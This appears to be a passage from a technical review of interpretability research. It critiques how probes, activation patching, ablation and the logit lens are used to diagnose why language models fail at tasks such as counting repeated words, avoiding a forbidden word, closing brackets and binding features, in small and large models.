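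| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

In the 1B model, ablation never corrected an error, and it made the one correct answer wrong. On the ten-apple prompt that the study is about, the model still answered 8 without the MLP that supposedly produced the 8. Other components must also push the output towards 8.

The evidence is better for the 3B model. Both kinds of ablation raised the right number's logit relative to the wrong one at every length, by 1.5 to 5.9. With the averaged output, the model gave the right count for nine and eleven apples, but not for ten. The right answer for eleven may be a coincidence. The model answers 11 when asked to count ten different words, so an average over such prompts may favour 11.

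The same MLP can push towards the wrong number even when the model succeeds. With the original wording, it adds 1.75 logits to the wrong number's lead over the right one. With a "how many" wording, it adds 1.06, yet the model gives the correct answer, 10. Separating the words with commas, line breaks or vertical bars reverses the push, and the model again answers 10. The MLP contributes to the error in the 3B model, but whether its push decides the answer depends on what else has reached the answering position.

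### Whether the probe found a count

The probes had only 13 prompts to learn from, with 3 to 15 apples, and each extra apple made the prompt longer. A probe could therefore succeed by reading the length of the prompt.

The result at the embedding layer is compatible with this. $R^2$ was −0.17 there, which Venkatesh takes as a sign that the count emerges during the model's computation. All the prompts end in the same token, so the probe's input never varies, and predicting each count from the average of the other 12 gives $1-(13/12)^2=-0.17$. But the last token's embedding also contains no information about its position, because these models apply rotary encoding inside attention, so count and length would both become readable after the first attention layer.

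Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over a prompt with $n$ apples and 50 other tokens. The apples' share is $n/(n+50)$, which rises from 6% with three apples to 23% with fifteen. A straight line fitted to this share predicts $n$ with an $R^2$ above 0.99, even though no component has counted the apples.

If a list contains only apples, its length determines the answer. The model still has to turn that length into a number, and if no layer does so, this is an encoding failure, because the information is missing in the form the task needs. A better test would keep every list at 15 words and vary how many are apples.

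At the final layer, the probe's $R^2$ was also higher in Llama-3.2-3B, which doesn't count correctly (0.93), than in the two models that do (0.86 and 0.84). A model may no longer store the count in a linear form once it has produced its answer, but if so, a high $R^2$ is poor evidence that a usable count was available.

### Averages that hide attention heads

Venkatesh also rejects attention as the cause, because attention is spread about as evenly over the list when all ten words are "apple" as when one is "banana". The measure is entropy, which reaches its maximum of 2.30 when all ten words get equal attention. For Llama-3.2-1B, entropy was 2.17 when every word was "apple" and 2.13 when one was "banana".

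The three models at issue also miscount the list with the banana, so for them this compares two failures. The measure also considers only how attention is divided within the list. A routing failure would involve a drop in the list's total share of attention, but the entropy could stay the same even if that share fell from 50% to 5%.

In one layer of Qwen2.5-3B, the banana got 0.36 times as much attention as a typical apple when averaged over heads, but one head gave it 5.9 times as much. Averaging over layers hides even more of this variation. The entropy result rules out a general collapse of attention onto a few words, but not a routing failure in a few heads.

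### Letter counting and the choice of failed prompts

Datta and colleagues found that the right letter count was readable at the end of the prompt, and they also used the logit lens to look for late suppression. They measured how far the probability of the model's chosen number exceeded that of the right one, before and after each part of the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, attention in the final layer widened this gap by about 9 percentage points, and the last two MLPs widened it by 8 and 4. In Llama-3.2-3B, the final MLP added about 7.5 points and attention only 0.2.

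These measurements come only from prompts that the models got wrong. Halfway through a model, the lens usually gives every number a tiny probability, so the gap starts near zero. At the output, the gap has to be positive because the model chose the wrong number. Some late component must therefore widen the gap, whether the model is overriding a usable count or falling back on a default because it never had a usable count. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answers 1, which would fit a default.

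Patching gives some independent support. When the researchers copied the output of one final-layer attention head from a run where the model favoured the right count into a run with a different word or letter, the right count's score fell. As with the late MLPs in the KEY1 experiments by Karim and colleagues, this could mean that the head suppresses whichever number scores highest, rather than the right count specifically. Either way, late suppression isn't confined to MLPs.

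### An instruction that fails to suppress a word

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) compares failures with successes throughout. Each of its 2,500 prompts asks Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for a one-word answer but forbids the obvious one, such as asking for the capital of France without the word "Paris". The information the model needs is the prohibition, which it has to use to suppress a word it would otherwise give.

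The stronger the model's preference for the word, the more often the instruction fails. Rana first measures $P_0$, the probability of the word without the instruction, and then fits the rate of violations over 40,000 sampled answers:

$$P(\text{violation})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,2.95-2.76P_0}}$$

This gives about 5% for a word that the model would never have chosen and 45% for one that it was certain to choose. Individual prompts vary widely around the curve. Failures are more common at high $P_0$, so a fair comparison needs prompts with similar $P_0$. The table covers prompts with $P_0$ of at least 0.8. A prompt is a failure if the model's most likely answer contains the forbidden word.

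| Measure at the answering position | Successes (465) | Failures (438) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the forbidden word in the instruction | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| Attention to "Do not" | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Attention to the question | 0.213 | 0.211 |
| Probability of the word's first token, no instruction | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Probability of the word's first token, with instruction | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Last MLP's contribution to the word's logit | +9.7 | +12.4 |
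| Last attention layer's contribution to the word's logit | −1.2 | −0.8 |

Under the logit lens, the forbidden word's probability stays near zero through layer 21 (layers are numbered 0 to 27), then rises in both successes and failures. In successes it peaks around layer 25 and falls, while in failures it keeps rising.

The attention figures average all 784 heads. If one head moved half of its attention away from "Do not", the average would change by only 0.0006. Rana also compares attention layer by layer, and the two groups still look nearly the same. The same shift would change a layer's average by 0.018, so the layer averages are better evidence than the whole-model average, although opposite changes in heads of the same layer could still cancel out.

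In the last two rows, the MLP's contribution differs by 2.8 logits between the groups and attention's by 0.4, so the MLP seems to account for most of the difference. But these are contributions to one word's logit, and the MLP may have raised competing words as well. Without the instruction, the contributions were nearly identical in the two groups. The instruction can reach the answering position only through attention, so the MLP's different behaviour must depend on what attention brought or on how that combined with the rest of the vector.

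### Patching in both directions

Rana then took 250 prompts, half of them failures, and replaced the vector at the answering position with the one from a run without the instruction, one layer at a time. Up to layer 17, this had almost no effect. In successes, it raised the probability of the forbidden word by at most 0.07 at any layer up to 25, by 0.24 at layer 26 and by 0.38 at layer 27. In failures, it lowered the probability, by up to 0.15 at layer 24. Rana concludes that the late layers carry the instruction's effect in both groups, making the forbidden word less likely in successes and more likely in failures.

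Layer 27 is the last layer, so the experiment's design guarantees the result there. The model makes the prediction it would have made without the instruction, and 0.38 is only the amount by which the instruction had suppressed the word.

The replacement at layer 25 is more informative because it left nothing about the instruction at the answering position, yet most of the suppression survived in successes. The last two layers must have retrieved the instruction again through attention. If attention delivers the prohibition this late when the model complies, a failure could come from attention delivering too little of it. Replacing one layer's attention output changed the probability by at most 0.10, but the last two layers may be able to compensate for each other. Rana did not patch MLP outputs separately, so the experiment can't show how much of the failure they cause.

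The opposite direction in failures depends partly on which prompts were tested. Rana chose equal numbers of prompts from five ranges of $P_0$, but 70% of all failures were in the highest range. In that range, the instruction lowered the word's probability by 0.19 on average even in failures, so undoing the instruction's effect at the last layer would raise the probability, as it does in successes. At low $P_0$, the instruction raised the probability by 0.41 on average in failures. Naming a word can evidently prompt the model to say it, but this is not the typical failure.

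### Why successes need measuring too

One explanation for such failures is that the model attends more to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not". Rana found this pattern in 90% of failures but also in 93% of successes, which a study of failures alone would have missed. Prompts with the pattern failed about 24% of the time, compared with 25% of all prompts, so the pattern does not indicate that a prompt is more likely to fail.

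A rise in the word's probability is a better sign. The instruction raised it in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. Even so, only about 41% of the prompts with such a rise failed.

An earlier version of the paper did not report how often these signs of failure also appeared in successful cases. Its code also applied the final normalisation twice in the logit lens, as Ruscio and Thompson's code once did, and its patching runs reused stored activations that earlier patches had altered. Rana corrected these errors and reran every experiment. Such coding errors are easy to miss because the code still produces plausible curves.

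### Restoring an answer and losing useful context

Patching can also restore an answer without locating a faulty component. Kukreja and colleagues found that an irrelevant sentence before "The capital of Germany is" lowers the logit of Berlin. They replaced the outputs of all attention heads in the middle third of the layers, at the last position only, with outputs from a run without the sentence. This reversed 41% to 90% of the drop in four of five models.

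Making the same replacement when the added sentence was helpful, such as "Germany's capital city is Berlin," removed 45% to 87% of the benefit. Qwen2.5-7B falls outside both ranges. In that model, the replacement restored nothing with a long irrelevant passage and removed 33% of the benefit with a helpful sentence. A short irrelevant passage caused no loss to restore.

The harm to useful context is unsurprising, because the replacement outputs come from a run without context and so undo whatever the added text did, good or bad. The experiment identifies attention in the middle layers, not a late MLP, as a place through which the effect of context passes.

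Blocking these heads from attending to the irrelevant text raised Berlin's logit by at most 0.17, so most of the loss did not come from information they took from that text. An analysis of 20 selected heads suggests that the irrelevant text instead competes with the question for attention in the softmax. In GPT-2 XL, a short irrelevant text reduced these heads' direct contribution to the right answer by 2.95 logits. Only 0.04 of this came from the content of the irrelevant text, and almost all the rest came from weaker contributions by the words of the question and the last position. The heads' attention to the irrelevant text rose by 25 percentage points, partly because they attended less to the question.

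A mask on these heads removes the irrelevant content and also strengthens the rest of their input. The researchers tested these two effects separately. With a long irrelevant text in GPT-2 XL, removing the content alone raised the log-probability of the right answer by 0.156, strengthening the rest alone raised it by 0.139, and doing both raised it by 0.277. In Llama-3.1-8B, doing both slightly lowered it.

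On four benchmarks, masking about ten attention heads recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text. Replacing the whole vector at the last position with the one from a run without that text recovered 97.6%, but in three of the four models the researchers did this at layer 30 of 32. A vector that close to the output nearly determines the model's answer.

### Reliable components that lose the vote

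The clearest evidence that a model can encode the right answer internally but override it comes from programming. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, ranging from 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on lines of code such as "print(str(str(str(123", which needs four closing brackets. The tokenizers have separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing brackets, so the model has to choose among them. Every model was right when the line needed one or two brackets, but all the GPT-2 models scored 0% when it needed four.

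The researchers applied the logit lens to the output of every attention head and many individual MLP neurons, and recorded how often each one favoured the right token. Most were reliable for only one particular number of brackets. A few heads did much better, including one in CodeLlama-7b that was right almost every time across all four versions of the task, while the full model averaged 96%. That head mainly attended to the first function name whose bracket was still open.

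They then multiplied the outputs of the most reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on lines that needed three or four brackets. Strengthening 60 heads brought all the models to about 100% on every version, except GPT-2 Small with four brackets.

The experiment by Rai and colleagues is stronger evidence for a readout failure than Chen's tool-selection experiment, in which boosting attention required knowing the right tool. Rai and colleagues strengthened the same heads whichever token was right, so the change cannot have supplied the answer. It also cannot have simply favoured longer strings of brackets, because accuracy on one and two brackets stayed nearly perfect. The heads were already writing the right answer at the answering position in a form the output layer could use, but too weakly for the model to output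 it.

It is less clear what overrode them. Strengthening 60 MLP neurons had no effect on GPT-2 XL with three brackets. The researchers suggest this is because a neuron adds a fixed vector multiplied by a positive or negative number, so it can favour one set of tokens or the opposite set but can't single out each of four tokens in turn. One CodeLlama neuron, for example, favours a single bracket when its multiplier is negative and both three and four brackets when it is positive.

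But 60 neurons are less than 0.1% of those in GPT-2 XL, while ten heads are nearly 1% of its heads, so the comparison is weak evidence about the MLPs as a whole. Rai and colleagues also did not weaken the components they consider faulty, which would have tested their explanation more directly. They assume that the components' contributions add together, and acknowledge that they could therefore miss components that suppress others. In Pythia-6.9B, boosting either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads raised accuracy on four brackets to about 100%, so the heads that raise accuracy when boosted are not necessarily the ones that normally determine the answer.

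### When attention heads do the overriding

Attention heads can also cause wrong answers in long chains of reasoning. Li and colleagues studied tasks in which a model has to repeat a simple step many times, such as following a series of actions by different people. With 50 actions, 78.6% of the errors by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct involved recalling the wrong name, which resembles choosing banana for KEY1.

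At the positions where these errors occurred, the outputs of two late attention heads contained both names. Under the logit lens, the wrong name had an average rank of 2.47 in those outputs and the right name 4.33. The right name had therefore reached the answering position, but the model still produced the wrong one.

Much of the rival's advantage came from earlier heads. Li and colleagues switched off one head at a time and found four whose removal raised the average probability of the right name by about 0.6. Three were in the first layer and one was near the middle of the model. They then tested such heads on 100 new errors and 300 new correct predictions from each of two tasks. Switching off a single head corrected many of the errors and left most of the correct predictions intact, whereas a general disruption of the model would probably have affected the correct predictions too.

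They also trained a small model to choose which heads to switch off during generation. Across seven tasks, this raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average accuracy from 41.7% to 48.5%, and to 61.3% when the researchers supplied the locations of the errors. Blocking the original token and sampling another helped little on one task and reduced accuracy on two others. The gains therefore depended on which heads they switched off, not just on forcing a different answer.

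In both these errors and the missing brackets, the right answer reached the answering position in a form the output layer could use, but a stronger signal overrode it, so they fit neither routing failure nor encoding failure. The evidence that late MLPs supply the stronger signal is weaker, and the best example is the 3B model in the counting experiment. Attention can also contribute to a readout failure, since the competing signal in the reasoning tasks depended on heads as early as the first layer.

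## Small models trained from scratch

When probing and patching indicate different faults in a pretrained model, it is hard to tell which is right, because nobody knows how the model works. Training a small network on an artificial task removes much of this uncertainty. Researchers can list every input, calculate the best achievable accuracy and often work out the mechanism, so they can check whether a diagnostic test gives the right answer.

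### Tests checked against known answers

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) compares probes of trained and untrained networks. The trained networks were two-layer transformers that learned from sequences generated by a process with four hidden states, each of which produces six visible symbols with different probabilities. For this process, an ideal predictor's beliefs about the current hidden state can be calculated exactly. In the easiest version of the task, a linear probe of the trained network explained 92.5% of the variance in these beliefs. This is weak evidence that the network had learned to track the hidden state, because a probe of an untrained network with the same architecture did almost as well, with an average error (KL divergence) of 0.032 against 0.029. In a harder version, the two errors were practically equal. The probe was reading traces of recent symbols that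 any such network passes along, trained or not.

Ablation has a similar problem. To test a *circuit*, a set of components that supposedly performs a task, researchers usually replace everything outside it and measure how closely the output still matches the full model's. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this method on ten benchmark models with known mechanisms, comparing pairs of circuits of equal size. When they replaced the other components with zeros, the circuit that was worse at reproducing the model's answers scored higher in 8% to 70% of pairs, depending on the task. When they used activations from other prompts instead, the range was 1% to 16%. Part of this difference arises because they also used activations from other prompts to decide which circuit was better. Still, zeroing did worse than averaging on all ten tasks, so there is reason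 to trust the averaged ablation more in cases like the apple-counting experiment, where the two disagreed.

### A world with 256 states

In *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers*, Yoshiyuki Ootani studies networks with one layer and about 6,000 parameters. Their world contains a left object and a right object, each with a shape and one other attribute. Each of the four features has four possible values, which gives 256 states. The network has to answer four types of question, such as "shape of left". Training leaves out "shape of right", so to answer it the network has to combine what it has learned about shapes with what it has learned about the right object. A random guess is right 25% of the time.

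Ootani supplied the state in several forms, which the paper calls routes. One form describes the objects in words. Another gives four index numbers, each with its own learned vector, and a third gives a *one-hot* vector, a list of 16 zeros and ones. Two more forms, a weak mix and a strong mix, imitate perception by mixing the features. A linear probe can read the features from the weak mix 95% of the time, but from the strong mix only 58% of the time. In all these forms, different states give different inputs, so missing information in the input can't explain any of the errors.

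Ootani trained ten networks on each form, saved checkpoints along the way, and trained linear probes to predict the right object's shape from the final token's vector. These are the results at the end of training, for the question type that training left out:

| Form of the input | Accuracy | Left shape given, when the two shapes differ | Probe accuracy | Probe minus random-label control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
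| Words | 24.1% | 51.0% | 27.8% | −1.3 points |
| Index numbers | 17.8% | 70.6% | 95.2% | 68.7 points |
| One-hot vector | 21.7% | 86.6% | 95.3% | 68.5 points |
| Weak mix | 17.3% | 43.1% | 96.3% | 68.2 points |
| Strong mix | 14.1% | 31.4% | 58.9% | 31.6 points |

No network learned to answer the new question, but the errors have different causes, which can't be identified from accuracy alone. A network that always answers with the left shape is right when the two shapes match. This happens 25% of the time, so its accuracy is the same as that of a network that guesses.

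### Three ways to miss the right shape

With words as input, a probe for the answer at the answering position beat its control by 21.5 points after five passes through the training data, but this advantage was gone by the end of training. Ootani describes the final answers as nearly unbiased guessing, but the 51% in the table is twice what guessing would give, so these networks also tended to answer about the wrong object. A shape missing from the answering position could reflect either a routing failure or an encoding failure.

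The first version of the paper also claimed that accuracy briefly rose above chance (25%) to 35.8% during this early phase. That figure was the average of each network's accuracy at its own best epoch, so it would exceed 25% even if every network were guessing. When all networks were measured at the same epoch, the highest average was 27.2%, which could be due to chance, and Ootani withdrew the claim. Selecting the best score from a large grid of probes inflates it in the same way.

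With index numbers or a one-hot vector, the right shape remained readable at every checkpoint, while the network answered with the left shape in up to 87% of the cases that could reveal the difference. Ootani added the state vector to every token, including the final one, so attention didn't have to move the shape there. Although the result looks like a clear readout failure, the probe's 95% score therefore shows only that the network didn't erase information Ootani had supplied.

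The network may also have failed to represent the question. The final vector may contain the right-hand object's shape but no usable signal that "shape of right" refers to it. The error would then be partly an encoding failure, because some of the information the task needs would be missing. A probe for the object that the question refers to could test this, but Ootani probed only for the answer.

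With the strong mix, the probe was right 58.9% of the time, almost exactly as often as a probe of the raw input. The network never separated the features that the input had mixed. The information was still present, since no two states had the same code, but even a nonlinear decoder recovered the features only 56% of the time. By the definition used here, this is an encoding failure, because the shape was never in a form usable for the task.

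These differences only partly predicted how easily training could repair the error. When Ootani included a random 20% of the "shape of right" cases in training, accuracy on the rest rose to 96% with the one-hot vector and 82% with index numbers, but only 48% with the strong mix. Networks with words as input, which had lost the answer entirely, also learned quickly. So retraining can efficiently repair a readout failure if the network was never trained on the question.

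### What changing the input adds to the probe

A readable shape might not affect the output, so Ootani also changed the objects and checked the answers. On the untrained question, the network answered with the value set for the right object's shape only 15% to 24% of the time. It answered with the value set for the left object's shape 71% of the time with index numbers and 86% with the one-hot vector. On the trained question "shape of left", the same networks always answered with the left object's shape. Leaving "shape of left" out of training instead reversed which object the network answered about.

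The intervention shows that the output depends on the wrong object, which the probe can't show. It adds less information about how often errors occur, because changing one shape only produces another of the 256 states, all of which the evaluation had already covered. That is presumably why 71% and 86% are close to the rates in the table.

The intervention also doesn't show whether the bias toward the left shape comes from attention, the MLP or the output layer, because changing the input changes every later vector. Ootani suggests patching internal activations to find out. It would also help to probe another version of the experiment, in which the state has its own token position and attention has to retrieve it. Accuracy in that version was still at or below chance, between 17% and 22%, but the paper reports probes only for the version that adds the state to every token.

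### Where attention has to point

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) covers the case that Ootani's design leaves out, in which attention has to retrieve the answer. Its networks have two layers, with one attention head per layer, and were trained on strings such as "([{}])", with 20 to 40 types of bracket. The correct closing bracket depends on the type of the most recent bracket that is still open, and that bracket's position is known exactly for every string.

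The networks were right at least 98% of the time even when the two brackets were ten or more positions apart. At closing brackets, the second layer gave more than 98% of its attention to the matching opening bracket, compared with less than 2% if attention were spread evenly. Probes on the last layer could also read, though less well, the depth (the number of brackets currently open) and the distance between two brackets in the tree that describes the nesting.

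The researchers then disrupted each of these in turn. The masking results come from four harder versions of the task, and the other results come from a single network with 64-dimensional vectors.

| Change | Fall in accuracy on distant pairs |
|---|---|
| Masking attention to the matching opening bracket | 96.7 points |
| Masking attention to a random position | 1.4 points |
| Removing 2 directions that encode distance | 0.0 points |
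| Removing 2 random directions | 19.7 points |
| Removing 16 directions that encode distance | 31.6 points |
| Removing 16 random directions | 62.5 points |

Removing the direction for depth also had almost no effect. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the network uses the attention link but not the readable directions for depth and distance.

The first half of this conclusion is well supported. The masked network is also a useful reference case because it has a routing failure by construction. The bracket's type is still present at its source position, but the mask prevents it from reaching the position that needs it. Nobody appears to have used this network to check whether probes at the two positions would diagnose the failure correctly.

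The second half is less certain. The probes read the last layer's output, and the researchers apparently removed the directions there too, after attention had retrieved the bracket. This test therefore can't show whether attention used depth or distance to find it. When they removed the directions from the queries and keys instead, attention to the matching bracket fell by 78 to 89 percentage points. They accept that attention probably uses these directions. But they removed 8 to 32 dimensions without comparing the effect with that of removing random ones. Removing random dimensions did a lot of damage in the table, so this second test doesn't settle the question either.

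Sharma and colleagues changed the type of an opening bracket, which made the network choose the wrong closing one. They then patched in vectors from the original run at the position of the closing bracket. Patching before the second attention layer corrected no errors, while patching after that layer corrected all of them. As they note, the second result was guaranteed, like that of Rana's patch at the last layer. The first result is informative because it shows that the first layer had not already brought the opening bracket's type to this position.

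### A probe that fails where the network succeeds

Sharma and colleagues also trained probes on sequences of up to 64 tokens and tested them on sequences of at least 128. The correlation between predicted and actual values fell from 0.67 to 0.18 for depth and from 0.35 to 0.18 for distance. Attention to the matching bracket stayed nearly perfect, and the network was still right at least 99.4% of the time.

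The network's training data included sequences of up to 512 tokens, so the longer sequences were evidently new only to the probes. The result therefore provides little evidence about how transformers handle unfamiliar lengths, but it does show how probes can mislead. Someone who looked only at the probe for depth might conclude that information fades in longer inputs, even though the network had no trouble with them. In the KEY1 task, a probe trained on prompts with 256 filler tokens and tested on prompts with 512 could give the same false impression of diffuse loss.

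Attention patterns aren't always as easy to read as they were here. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) proves that transformers can handle bracket strings well, including unfamiliar ones, without attention patterns that reflect how the brackets match. Even in Sharma and colleagues' experiments, one network did the retrieval in its first layer instead of its second. They saw similar variation when they trained four networks to match a verb to its subject. Masking the link from verb to subject in the second layer reduced three of them to guessing, but for the fourth they had to mask it in both layers.

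### Binding without a readable link

The proposed probe for the KEY1 task tests for the link to KEY1 at apple's own position. *Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio et al., 2026) describes a network that solves a similar task without forming such a link. The prompt lists coloured shapes, such as "red circle, green triangle", then assigns an item to each shape and asks which item goes with red. The 12-layer network was trained on prompts with at most eight shapes.

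The researchers masked attention between pairs of tokens and probed every kind of token in every layer. After training on text alone, the network worked by position:

1. The word "red" in the question attends to "red" in the list and copies its place, the first pair.
2. In the assignments, "circle" attends to "circle" in the list and also copies the first place, and the item next to it copies this in turn.
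3. The answering position looks for the item marked with the first place.

The network does not combine colours with shapes within the list. A probe at "circle" could read the shape's place in the list but not its colour, and masking attention between the colours and shapes did little harm. A researcher who probed for the colour at "circle" would wrongly diagnose an encoding failure, even though the network answers every familiar prompt correctly. Running the same probe on successful prompts would reveal the mistake, because it would find no colour at "circle" in those either.

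With more than eight shapes, accuracy fell to 37.2%. Buzeta and colleagues plausibly attribute this to unfamiliar places in the list. The drop could be an encoding failure, if the network can't represent the twelfth place, for example, or a routing failure, if the answering position attends to an item with the wrong place. The paper uses probes and knockouts to study how the network solves the task, but doesn't analyse the failed long prompts separately.

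### What visual training changed

The researchers continued training with pictures of the shapes in place of the list, then returned to text. Accuracy on long text prompts rose to 69.5%, although the network had still not been trained on prompts with more than eight shapes. The vector at "circle" now took in the colour red from the neighbouring token, so the colour was readable at the shape's position. In some networks this colour then travelled to the item, while in others it was used at the question to find the word "circle". All the networks trained on images matched by content in one of these ways, whereas all those trained on text alone matched by position.

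A separate test supports this. The researchers built pairs of prompts for which the two methods predict different answers, patched activations from one prompt into the other, and checked which prediction was correct.

Images may not be the cause, although Buzeta and colleagues suggest that pictures discourage counting because a shape can appear anywhere in them. Before its visual training, the network had also trained on text with 100 meaningless tokens between the pairs, which alone raised accuracy on long prompts from 37.2% to 57.5%. The fairer measure of the effect of visual training is therefore the rise from 57.5% to 69.5%, which could be chance given standard errors of 6.8 and 3.3 points. The network had also trained on a simpler task, directly identifying which shape goes with a colour. This task rewards the same link that later appeared, and the study includes no network trained on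 it with text alone.

Results from larger models are more mixed. On a text retrieval task, Qwen3-VL-8B, which accepts images, scored 76.0%, while the text-only Qwen3-8B scored 62.6%. Patching showed that the ratio of matching by content to matching by position was also higher in the image model, at 2.46 against 1.82. Two older generations of Qwen differed in the same direction, but only slightly. The ratio was above 1 in all three text-only models, so they relied on content more than position before any visual training. Masking every pair of tokens would have taken too much computation at this size, so the researchers used only patching and probes.

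### From small networks to large ones

Ootani's networks had the same basic design and were given the same question, with only the form of the input differing. Some lost the answer, while others retained it but gave a wrong one. Finding one of these faults in a transformer on one task is therefore weak evidence that the same fault will occur on another. The large models in Brauer and colleagues' experiment also varied in this way. In DeepSeek V3, the intermediate word was somewhat less readable in failures than in successes on questions about capital cities, but about as readable in failures (84%) as in successes (77%) on similar questions about chemical elements.

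Small networks also often fail because they haven't learned the task, whereas the models in the KEY1 experiments answer correctly when there is less filler. *State Space Attention* (2026) reports that the best of 24 training recipes for small transformers solved only six of twelve retrieval cases, and that no recipe worked for all three random starting points of any task. These transformers had access to the whole prompt, so the paper attributes the failures to selection, which would make them routing failures. After longer training on ordinary language, the networks solved all twelve cases. A fault that is common in networks trained only on an artificial task may therefore be rare in pretrained models.

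Small models' lack of redundancy matters most for experiments that mask or remove something. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a network to choose between two names, as in the sentence about Mary and John. One layer with two heads solved a symbolic version of the task perfectly, while GPT-2 small uses several groups of heads in successive layers. But Adhikari's task had only six names and 60 possible prompts, so it didn't require a more general solution. In the bracket networks, a single head carried the answer, so masking one link was almost certain to severely damage performance. A large model may have other heads that can do the same job. In Pythia-6.9B, for example, Rai and colleagues could correct the missing brackets by strengthening either of two separate sets of heads. If masking one link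 in such a model changes nothing, attention may still deliver the answer through other heads.

Small networks are therefore more useful for exposing bad tests than for predicting which fault a large model has. If even one network, of any size, answers correctly without a readable link, then a missing link doesn't prove an encoding failure. To confirm that a test works in large models, researchers also need cases in those models where the mechanism is known. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) creates such cases by planting artificial pathways in pretrained models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. Each pathway responds to a chosen direction in the input of a late MLP, and the benchmark runs 1,500 interventions on each altered model. Because the researchers built the pathway, they can check whether an intervention acted through it, but the rest of the model remains poorly understood.

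## Comparing models of different sizes

Small artificial networks are a poor guide to which faults large models have, so some researchers run the same test on pretrained models of several sizes. This comparison, called a scale sweep, can show what improves as models grow, which is a clue to what limited the smaller ones.

### What a trend with size can show

Suppose a probe at the answering position is right 95% of the time in every model, while the models' own accuracy rises from 50% to 90%. This suggests that the larger models have fewer readout failures, meaning they are better at using information that the smaller ones also had. But the larger models may instead receive a stronger signal, since a probe can detect even a weak one. If the probe's accuracy rises along with the models', the smaller models probably lacked the information at that position. Either an encoding failure or a routing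 failure would explain this, so the comparison also needs a probe at the source position to tell them apart.

Two invented examples show how the comparison can mislead:

| Example | Measure | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Probe accuracy | 90% | 99% |
| Ceiling | Model's accuracy | 60% | 94% |
| Answer format | Probe accuracy | 90% | 92% |
| Answer format | Model's accuracy when it writes freely | 40% | 85% |
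| Answer format | Model's accuracy when it must choose from a list | 82% | 86% |

In the ceiling example, the gap shrinks from 30 points to 5, but the probe had little room to improve. On a log-odds scale, the gap does not narrow. The probe's odds of a right answer are 6 times the model's at the small size (9 to 1 versus 1.5 to 1) and 6.3 times at the large size (99 to 1 versus about 15.7 to 1).

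In the other example, the gap falls from 50 points to 7 when the models write freely, but only from 8 to 6 when they choose from a list. Most of the improvement comes from answering in the required form.

### Counting the items in a list

*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest match to the simple pattern of better use. The team asked models how many words were in each of 520 bracketed lists of 3 to 15 common words, and trained a probe on the last layer at the answering position.

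| Model | Probe accuracy | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92.7% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 92.3% | 70.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.8% | 88.7% |

The probe was already accurate at 14B, so most of the improvement must come from how the models used the information. The researchers ran the 72B model with its parameters compressed to 4 bits, which is more likely to have hurt its accuracy than helped it. As with the lists of repeated words, the probe's accuracy may partly reflect the prompt's length. The researchers used only the 32B model to test whether the probe transfers to other kinds of list.

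The type of error also changed with size. The 14B and 32B models often gave a nearby even number when the right answer was odd. Their accuracy was 36 and 40 points lower on lists of 11, 13 or 15 items than on lists of 10, 12 or 14, while the difference at 72B was 10 points. Google's Gemma 2 models showed no steady trend. The 27B model did better on even lengths and the 9B model on odd ones.

To test a late MLP, Ait Hou and colleagues reversed its output at half strength. This corrected about 25% of the odd-length failures at 14B and 20% at 32B. Across all lengths at 32B, however, it corrected 84 answers and made 182 correct answers wrong. They did not try it at 72B, the model that counts best, so the sweep can't show whether this MLP matters less there.

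### Where repeated-word counting starts to work

In Venkatesh's experiment, the Qwen2.5 models start to count ten apples correctly somewhere between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. But this boundary depends on the format, because the 1.5B model also succeeds when commas separate the words.

The larger models still fail when a banana replaces one of the apples. The right answer is 9, but the 3B model answers 10 and the 7B model answers 8. Venkatesh concludes that both miss the odd word. That is plausible for the 3B model, which may mostly be counting words, although it answers 0 when every word is "banana". The 7B model's answer of 8 is harder to explain as missing the banana.

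A further test put the banana in each of the ten positions and counted any answer other than 10 as detection. Both models detected it only in the seventh, eighth and tenth positions. This conflicts with the main test, where the banana was fifth and the 7B model's answer of 8 would have counted as detection. With two odd words, both models usually detected them, so the larger model had no clear advantage. Each condition used only one prompt, too few to establish a size boundary for either skill.

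### Spelling in sixteen models

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, ran a much broader study of 16 open models from seven families, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The eleven tasks tested knowledge of the letters in English words, such as the last letter of "cat". The researchers probed the word's own tokens in a sentence that didn't ask about spelling, and the position where the model answers after a question. No word appeared in both the probes' training and test data. They counted only a probe's accuracy above a baseline, which was the best score they could reach from simple facts such as the word's length and its set of letters.

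For the last letter, the signal at the word's own position was above the floor in every model but did not grow reliably with size. About 70% of it was already in the token embedding. The signal at the answering position did grow with size. It was 25.7 points above the floor in Qwen3-0.6B, compared with 30.7 at the word, and 43.4 points above the floor in Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, compared with 34.4 at the word.

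If small models had routing failures, one would expect a steady signal at the source and a growing signal at the answering position, as seen here. Their errors on this task are therefore unlikely to come from missing spelling information at the word. But better routing may not fully explain the growth, because in large models the answering position holds more readable information than the source does. The layers may combine information from several tokens of the word, compute something new, or convert the letter into a form that a linear probe reads more easily. Acharya and colleagues avoid the word "routing" for this reason. The growth occurred only in the later layers, and about 70% of the question's effect on the last-letter signal depended on the question asking for that letter rather than something else about the word.

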